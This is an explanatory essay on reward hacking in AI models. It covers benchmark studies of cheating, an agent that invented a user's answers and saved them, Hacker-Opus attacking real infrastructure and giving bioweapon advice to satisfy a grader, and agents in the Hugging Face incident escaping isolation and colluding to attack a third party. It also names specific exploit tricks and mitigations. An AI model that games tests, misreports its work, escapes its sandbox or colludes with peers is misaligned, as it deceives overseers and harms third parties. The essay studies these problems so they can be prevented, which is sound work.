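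When a reward model grades answers, the model in training can learn to exploit quirks in the scores. An odd example comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers. Staff traced the habit to Nerdy, a playful personality that users could select. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited, a reward signal meant to encourage that style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", roughly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

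During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy personality as in samples with it. OpenAI's explanation is that some of the goblin-filled answers ended up among the examples that models later learned to imitate. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. Mentioning goblins isn't cheating, but it was a superficial feature that earned extra reward, and optimisation multiplied it, as in the earlier example with three outputs.

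Finally, an agent can overstate its success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an August 2026 study by the research organisation Transluce, describes an agent that had to interview a user about a software project and record the user's decisions for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen questions came back unanswered. Each time, the agent named in its reasoning a specific choice the user had supposedly made. It then saved these decisions to a file. When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted making them up.

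Models can game their rewards outside programming too. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended, five of which involved no coding. In one, a customer service agent had to send every customer a link for rating its work, and could raise its average rating by withholding the link from angry customers. In another, an email assistant could hide a message that recommended a better email assistant.

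### How often do models do this?

METR reported in 2025 that o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which covers AI research. On one RE-Bench task, it hacked in every run. METR suspects that the rate is higher on RE-Bench because the model can see the entire scoring function, which makes it easier to bypass and may also suggest the idea. To find cases, METR's staff looked for implausibly high scores, had another model read the transcripts, and checked the suspicious ones by hand. In a comparison, each method missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates are probably higher.

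METR also tried asking o3 not to cheat, adding different instructions to the prompt for one task and running the model 20 times with each. Telling it to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs, though METR concedes the scenario was contrived. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

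A rate like this depends on someone's judgement of what counts as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids that problem by using tasks that no model can pass honestly. It changes the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. For example, if the specification implies that a function should return 4, the altered test requires 5. The model is told to follow the specification, so any pass means that the model broke its instructions.

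GPT-5 passed 76 percent of a set of tasks that could be passed only by cheating. The tasks were based on SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real software projects. It passed 54 percent of a version in which two tests contradicted each other, but only 2.9 percent of short programming puzzles with one altered test. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, which the instructions forbade. OpenAI's models also used subtler methods, such as redefining "equals" so that every comparison came out true, or counting how often a test called a function and changing the answer on the second call. Because honest work could not succeed on any of these tasks, the rates don't measure how often models cheat on ordinary ones.

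Instructions mattered far more here than in METR's experiment. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 percent under a strict one, while o3 fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent. The strict prompt forbade cheating and also told the model to stop and explain what was wrong with the tests. In the SWE-bench version, letting GPT-5 hand the task to a human cut its cheating from 54 to 9 percent. Models may respond better to an allowed alternative than to a prohibition, though the difference between the two experiments could also come from their tasks, and the option to hand off the task reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1.

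*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) studied tasks that can be solved honestly. In one, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. In one run, o3 listed the files in its folder, found one that belonged to the grader, and copied the answers in two steps. Across 13 models, the rate of such exploits ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

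Thaman then closed these loopholes, for instance by moving the grader's files out of the agent's reach. Exploits fell from about 6.5 percent of runs to 0.8 percent, a relative drop of 87.7 percent. The models still solved as many tasks, so they had mostly been cheating on tasks they could solve legitimately. Even models that hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder ones.

Thaman finds that reinforcement learning greatly increases gaming, as do Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3 has the same underlying network as R1-Zero and learned from the same text, but its later training relied mainly on imitation, and it exploited only 0.6 percent of Thaman's tasks. In the eight settings, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for *reasoning*, which teaches a model to work through a problem in writing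 before it answers. Gaming rose in every pair, by between 32 and 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. The larger increase in coding would fit with models learning to game while training on code, but part of the rise may reflect skill, since the models without this training sometimes could not get far enough in a task to game it.

Cheating in real work is much rarer than in these tests. Transluce's staff had a model search 8,600 coding sessions for overselling and for "monitor evasion", where an agent weakens a check on its work without permission. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling in 1.8 percent of sessions in a public collection and severe evasion in 1.9 percent. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1 and 0.0 percent. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe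 evasion cases, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that the agents could break. The 1.9 percent is therefore a poor guide to what a typical user should expect, but the behaviour does occur outside the laboratory. The study also mentions a much more serious incident, in which an internal OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's production database to cheat on an evaluation.

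### Do models know that they are cheating?

METR points out that the boat program had no concept of a race, so it could not have known it was doing anything wrong. Language models usually have the relevant knowledge. In another METR task, o3 had to write a very fast program. It planned to search the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and to disable the step that made the timing accurate. METR asked it ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.

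Knowing, in this sense, means that the model classifies the act correctly when asked. That classification may not have influenced the act, and a model's answers about itself can be false. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it.

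Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72 percent of exploit episodes, but many of these rationales presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the script that checks submissions, found that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results. Its reasoning described this as prioritising a valid submission under time pressure. These experiments can't settle whether there is any awareness behind such reasoning. For developers, it matters more that the model had the information it needed to recognise the problem, so explaining the task better may not be enough.

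METR adds that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. On METR's account, the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and continued to cheat on tasks that looked similar.

Many of these tasks arguably never made clear what was allowed. The loosest prompt in ImpossibleBench told the model to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that chose to pass the tests was still following one of its two instructions. METR left one task out of its count because models may have forgotten an unusual rule. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of eight models on twenty tasks, concludes that some of the searches it flagged as hacking were more likely ordinary engineering.

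Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this objection with simple grid games, one of them a boat race. Their standard prompt listed the possible moves but did not mention the goal. With that prompt, Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9 on a hidden measure of real progress, where the maximum was about 45. When they told it to complete laps, it scored 22. They argue that ambiguity is not the main cause, since a sibling model trained to reason scored 48 without being told the goal. But these are two different models, and the weaker one may be bad at navigating a grid. The first model's improvement from −9 to 22 supports the objection more than they acknowledge.

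Ambiguous instructions do not explain all of this behavior. GPT-5 still cheated on 54 percent of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests, and o3 kept reward hacking after METR explicitly told it not to.

### Why METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, and tried to estimate its *50% time horizon*, the length of task that it would complete half the time. Length here means the time a person would need, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimates the horizon from how consistently the model completes each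 one.

To calculate the horizon, METR has to decide whether each run succeeded. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30 percent of the time and its horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is above 20 hours. If METR drops the four runs with cheating, the model succeeds on three of the remaining six and its horizon is about 20 hours.

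With most models this hardly matters, because they rarely cheat. But METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimates came out as follows:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
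|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have done the work honestly. Counting it as success credits Sol with skills it never showed, and the tasks are far too short to support an estimate of 270 hours. Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. A model may also cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest, in which case the remaining runs would make it look more capable than it is.

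METR fell back on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and judged from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

An audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, suggests how large the errors can be. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max solved 87.1 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but had retrieved the known fix in 63 percent of those successes, usually from the public web. Treating these as failures, as METR usually does, would lower the score to about 32 percent. When Cursor removed the git history and blocked most internet access, the model scored 73.0 percent. So Opus could have solved most of the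 problems whose answers it looked up, and METR's usual rule would have understated its ability by more than half.

The audit again raises the question of ambiguity, because looking up an existing fix is often good practice in real programming. Jain accepts that some tests should allow it, but objects that their scores then measure both coding and searching, while readers take them to measure only coding.

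### Do more capable models cheat more?

Krakovna and colleagues expected stronger algorithms to find loopholes that weaker ones miss, and much of the evidence supports this. In ImpossibleBench, the more capable models generally cheated more. In Cursor's audit, closing the loopholes lowered Opus 4.8 Max's score on SWE-bench Pro by 14.1 points, but lowered the older Opus 4.6's score by less than one point. METR had the impression that o3 hacked substantially more than earlier models, and a year later Sol set a new record for hacking.

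There are clear exceptions. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost less than four points when Cursor sealed off a related benchmark, while Opus 4.8 Max lost nine.

SpecBench seems to show the opposite trend. Zhao and colleagues gave agents tests that each check one feature, and withheld tests that combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden test scores also grew with project size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

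Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking. The gap measures how far the visible tests overstate the quality of the work, but it can't distinguish a lookup table from a program written in good faith whose parts don't work together. Weaker models presumably write more programs of the second kind, so SpecBench is poor evidence that weaker models cheat more.

The longest series of comparable models comes from Scale AI. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 runs that had passed five benchmarks. They counted a pass as a violation only if the record showed a concrete exploit, a knowing choice to use it and an effect on the grade. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation changed as follows:

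| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Cheating rose steeply as models improved, then fell steeply with further improvement. It depends just as much on the benchmark. Fable 5 had violations on only 1.5 percent of the tasks it passed in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Most violations on SWE-bench Pro exploited a few loopholes, chiefly the git history.

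In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), agents had to improve other models, and whether they hacked depended mainly on the task. No agent hacked on a set of mathematics problems. Where hacking was possible, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did it most, nearly always by writing training examples to match the test questions they had failed. The GPT models hacked rarely, mostly by repeating the same training with different random starting points and reporting the best result. This is an example of regressional Goodhart's law, because picking the highest score also selects for luck.

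A model's capability therefore seems to determine which loopholes it can exploit, while its training largely determines whether it exploits them. A developer can't assume that the next model will cheat more than the last, or that it will no longer cheat.

### Models released in autumn 2026

Several results suggest that the drop in Scale AI's figures is real. For example, violations fell from 67 percent for Fable 5 to 11 percent for Fable 5.1 on the 36 tasks that both models passed. The drop is therefore not entirely due to Fable 5.1 failing tasks on which Fable 5 had cheated, which would remove those tasks from the comparison. A more serious weakness is that Luo and colleagues did not give all the models the same access to the web and the git history, so some may have had fewer chances to cheat.

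Other tests had similar results. *Coding or Cheating?* found little of the cheating in recent Claude models that users had reported in earlier ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December test by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one failure, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

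The improvement may partly depend on whether a model recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a quick study presented as tentative, peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs on an unfinished benchmark, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. In one environment designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also misdescribed some of its solutions so convincingly that peralice at first mistook the cheating for a bug in the grader, and it exploited an unintentionally flawed task from an ordinary coding benchmark.

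METR had anticipated this difficulty after testing Sol. It said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer of these faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Tests based on ordinary work are harder for a model to recognise, and the change looks smaller there. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its employees, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in Sol. These signs cover more than cheating, so the result can't be compared directly with the drop from 68 percent to zero on SWE-bench Pro.

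## What happens when a model learns that cheating pays?

Training can turn an occasional cheat into a habit. When a cheat scores well, the model uses it more often, which gives training more chances to reinforce it. Training may also strengthen a broader tendency, such as looking for hidden answers or doing whatever a grader seems to reward. The model could then cheat in tasks where cheating was never rewarded.

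### How fast a cheat can spread

Suppose a model cheats in one attempt out of 1,000, cheating always passes, and honest attempts pass 20 percent of the time. Suppose also that each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to its average score. The odds of cheating then grow fivefold per round, so cheating makes up about 38 percent of attempts after four rounds and 94 percent after six. If honest attempts pass 90 percent of the time, the odds grow by only a ninth per round, and cheating takes about 66 rounds to reach half of all attempts. On an impossible task, only cheating earns reward. Real updates are smaller and messier, but cheating still has the greatest advantage where honest work mostly fails.

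OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives two examples from the company's own training runs. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, but could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs. It exploited a flaw in this set-up to get the original and copied it into its submission. This earned a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a test website, but its interface had no function for setting the time. It explored its environment until it found a way to take control of the machine, changed the time there, and also earned a reward.

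The second example is less clearly a cheat, because the agent produced the result the task demanded and had no permitted way to do so. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks but concedes that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem has an intended solution. Each broken task that remains can teach a model that it will be rewarded for going beyond the tools it was given.

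### From cheating to other misbehaviour

*Fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, is an inexpensive way to look for wider effects. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models on reward hacks in harmless tasks such as poetry and simple coding. The models then wrote fantasies about establishing dictatorships and encouraged harmful actions. Researchers call this spread from narrow examples to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*. According to the post, the model infers a role from the examples. Someone who writes a text full of cheating may well behave badly in other ways too, and the model keeps playing that role.

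*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported a weaker effect in OpenAI's models. The researchers tested a version of o3-mini that had learned to reward hack and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on records of hacking. Both scored 0 percent on the main test of misalignment, though some misaligned behaviour appeared elsewhere. In the GPT-4o version, an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona also became more active, which they regard as a possible early warning. Learning to hack therefore doesn't always lead to broader misalignment, and a test that asks for a model's opinions may miss the misalignment that does occur.

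Fine-tuning also differs from the loop described above because the model copies cheats that somebody else wrote instead of discovering its own. Even reading about cheating can change how much a model cheats. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but never demonstrated it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). The models then hacked more or less than before, depending on the documents. An experiment that first teaches a model about hacks and then rewards them therefore mixes the effects of the teaching and the reward.

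Experiments with reinforcement learning come closer to how developers train models, and MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published one in November 2025. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite it as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. They interpret this as the model learning to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. They add that inoculation prompting, which narrows the gap between what the training prompt asks for and what the grader rewards, prevents only part of the damage.

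A later Anthropic experiment used much more of the company's real training material. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus with large-scale reinforcement learning in 80 production environments they knew to be hackable, as described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible stand-in for what a real training run might produce if Anthropic had not put significant effort into preventing and detecting reward hacking.

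After learning to cheat, Hacker-Opus also did far worse things in tests. In one simulated cybersecurity exercise, the prompt stated that the model had access to the real internet and that targets outside the exercise were out of scope. Hacker-Opus described outside infrastructure as real and attacked it anyway. In another exercise, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the site appeared real, then attacked it to get the answer key. The version of the model from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and to satisfy a grader, it gave advice on building biological weapons.

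Hacker-Opus appeared to misbehave only when a test had an obvious grader and an opportunity to score well by behaving badly. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or attempts to gain reward beyond the task at hand. This fault is narrower than the dictatorship fantasies in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, but harder to find. Qi and colleagues say it is very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that anything is wrong with the model.

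The 80 environments make this experiment more realistic than fine-tuning on written examples, but the researchers picked them for their loopholes. A normal training run has a much smaller share of hackable tasks, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. Hacker-Opus had also had much more reinforcement learning than the earlier version it was compared with, which might make any model more persistent. A third version, trained for just as long on the same tasks with the loopholes closed, would separate this effect from that of rewarded cheating. Qi and colleagues are right to conclude only that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for the cyberattacks by AI agents that companies disclosed in 2026.

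### Does a model follow its grader or its developers?

A model that always skips difficult unit tests may have learned only that trick. Another model may work out what its grader rewards and act accordingly, which Højmark and colleagues call *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model behaves well as long as good behaviour scores well, so it may never cheat. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, the model's actions look exactly like those of a model that follows the developer's intentions.

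Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They generated thousands of articles, memos and textbook passages about an imaginary world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code, while another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy used the style 90 percent of the time and the second used it 30 percent of the time, the gap would be 60 percentage points in the grader's favour.

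The documents had to describe both parties' preferences because, in early experiments that described only one party's, models often assumed that the other shared it. A model might then adopt the grader's style only because it inferred that users liked it too. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

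To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap for each version favoured the party that version was trained to please. The version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests, mainly, the researchers think, because it had learned its preference less well.

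They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that trained only for capabilities, with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

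A further test concerned honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty, or the reverse. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
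|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its leaders supposedly wanted the task finished no matter what. The two checkpoints differed in a similar way in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

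The method also shows a link between reward-seeking and rewarded cheating. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had independently trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to alter the unit tests. For gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points on one coding style. For Kimi K2.5, which Redwood judged to have internalised hacking less strongly, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The gap grew in both models, but the size of the effect evidently varies a great deal between models.

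None of this describes the o3 that the public used, which had safety training. But safety training may not solve the problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, argues that punishing bad behaviour may only change a model's beliefs about what graders reward, citing the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The researchers' longer paper mentions earlier work in which safety training carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

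### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a known software weakness into a working attack and retrieve a secret text, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but some found ways to contact one another and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, though Sol agents also took part.

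OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. After the incident, it used automatic monitors to search the written reasoning from past training runs. In one run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and grading code, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools. Some of this earned rewards, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more inclined to do similar things in the cybersecurity tests. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data, also rose sharply during training. OpenAI believes these grew out of legitimate exercises in which agents learned to divide up work.

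The model then faced ExploitGym tasks that honest work had never solved. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

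An agent stuck on one of these tasks would fail if it reported that the task was impossible or kept trying honestly, but it had some chance of passing if it cheated. OpenAI describes this as the lack of a safe exit. The company paused part of its training after the incident, and has since been expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

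Most of the agents' effort didn't improve their scores. They had read the published ExploitGym paper and code, which describe two checks: whether the flag is correct, and whether the agent obtained it by exploiting the intended weakness. Most already had the correct flag by cheating but believed the second check would catch them, and in many cases they kept working on the attack for days after finding the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader never made the second check.

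METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood, reaches a similar view of the motive. The agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that this differs from the common description of the attack as a theft of test answers. The agents' focus on the grader also fits reward-seeking better than a narrow habit of cheating. A model that had merely learned to copy answers would have submitted the flag and stopped, but these agents acted on a mistaken belief about what the grader would accept.

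The evidence about training is weaker than the evidence about the attack. OpenAI reports that rewarded probing rose and that the model later probed its test environment, but it has no otherwise identical model that never earned those rewards for comparison. The terms of METR's investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the explanation depends on OpenAI's own account. Hacker-Opus provides some of the missing evidence, since it behaved in much the same way in a simulation of the incident and its earlier version did not.

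### Other explanations for the incident

Persistence explains some of what happened. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI describing the internal model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", and agents that used more reasoning were more likely to end up on the message board. Spending longer on the task could be enough to cause this. If an agent has a 1 percent chance per hour of stumbling on a way out, it has about a 10 percent chance over 10 hours and a 63 percent chance over 100. Persistence accounts for the length of the search, but a persistent agent could also have spent all its time on the assigned software. Being rewarded for probing helps to explain why the agents went out of bounds.

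Missing safeguards are another possible explanation. The tests ran without the protections that OpenAI's public products have. When OpenAI later repeated them with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Monitoring can stop an attack, but its absence doesn't explain why a model attempts one. The effect of the prompt and software is more informative, because it means that whatever the model learned in training depended heavily on context. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the agents' prompt, which makes it harder to judge how clearly they were told to stay within bounds.

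The agents also influenced one another. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 already active there when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined, although they recognised that it was out of scope and unethical.

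METR found that the agents' reasoning showed a general inclination to help peers, and some agents ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own chances of completing their task. This behaviour counts against the view that each agent was simply maximising its score. But the sacrifice was often smaller than it looks, because recruiting agents often chose volunteers with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose since it had already seen its flag. Even so, a habit of collaboration that training had rewarded elsewhere probably matters as much here as a habit of cheating.

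Peer influence can't be necessary for this kind of behaviour, however. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and each run involved only one instance. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked third parties after it was unable to abort its task, which again suggests that it is dangerous to give a model no way to stop.

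In the same investigation, Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which kept interpreting evidence of the real internet as part of a simulation, in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic's researchers looked for the origin of this biased reasoning in training and found no single cause. Examples occurred during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, so the rewards do not seem to have encouraged the reasoning directly. Rewarded cheating may therefore explain why a model looks for forbidden shortcuts, but not how it justifies using them.

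Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part. One read about the break-in on the board, described it as clearly unethical and left. Another objected when a peer suggested emailing a dataset's owner to request access, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. These agents had the same kind of training and faced the same benchmark as the others, so a history of rewarded probing makes an attack more likely but doesn't determine what each agent will do. Refusals may also have been more common than the figure of over 90 percent implies, because METR calculated it only for agents that had spent at least four hours on the board before the attack started, which excludes those that had already left.

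A few refusals offer little protection at this scale, though. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if 99 percent of 10,000 agents decline to join an attack, 100 remain to carry it out.

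## Can training rewards be made harder to game?

The most direct remedy is to take away the means of cheating. When developers build a training task from an old software bug, they can delete the part of the git history that contains the programmers' fix and keep the grading tests where the agent can't read or edit them. Hidden tests also make it useless for the model to hard-code answers to specific inputs, since it hasn't seen the inputs that will be tested. Such hardening cut exploits by 87.7 percent in Thaman's benchmark. Preventing exploits is harder during training, because the model may get better at finding loopholes as it learns.

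### Closing loopholes during training

The Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba ran into this problem while training a coding model on real software bugs. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team had removed each project's link to its online copy, along with other traces of later changes. Later in training, some agents began trying to reconnect the project to GitHub, which hosts the original code, and others tried to download a fresh copy. Agents need network access to install software and read documentation, so the team blocked only commands that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git" or "curl", the names of programs that can fetch files. The agent then received a message explaining what it had done wrong.

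After inspecting runs by hand, the team reported that the rule had effectively eliminated reward hacking, but it gave no count. The rule matches words, so an agent might get past it by writing the same request in another form.

A block may also affect what the model does once the block is gone. In *SWE-Master* (2026), researchers trained a coding model under a similar restriction and then lifted the restriction for a test. The model tried to exploit the git history, but it scored slightly lower with the extra access. The researchers think this is because it had never learned to exploit the history, so its attempts worked less well than ordinary problem-solving.

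Finding every leak takes a lot of work. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied solutions from leftover build files, duplicate source folders and the git history. The developers removed all of these and restored the test files so that an agent's edits could not affect its score. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more systematic search, in which a dedicated "hack agent" attacks the prepared tasks. The developers fix whatever holes it finds and run it again, until it can no longer find an exploit in any task. This rules out only the exploits that the hack agent can find, so a model that gets better at hacking during training may find others.

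Some tasks are faulty without any leak. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a later study by the Qwen team, describes instructions that refer to private Slack discussions and tests that require the model to reproduce a typo. The team built an AI judge that explores each task and decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. Training on the tasks that passed this filter improved results on two benchmarks and left results on a third benchmark about the same. The judge's best version scored only about 81 out of 100 at deciding whether tests match instructions, as measured by F1, which combines false alarms and misses.

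Faulty tasks were much more common among those that an earlier model had never solved. A developer who keeps unsolved tasks in training to challenge the model may therefore be keeping tasks that it can pass only by cheating.

### Grading how the work was done

Ordinary tests check only the finished code, so they can't distinguish a fix the agent worked out from one it copied. The Qwen team reviewed agents' behavior after closing the known leaks. Agents that retrieved a published solution passed 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent overall, while those that tampered with the grading code passed less often than average. The results are only correlations, and agents may tamper mainly on the hardest tasks, but the results suggest that copying still helped agents pass.

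The team then added a monitor that examines the whole run, including the commands, network requests, opened files and final code. If the run matches a known shortcut, such as looking up the original fix on GitHub, the monitor lowers the reward for that behaviour. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looks through new runs for unfamiliar tricks, and the team adds the recurring ones to the monitor's list. These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench:

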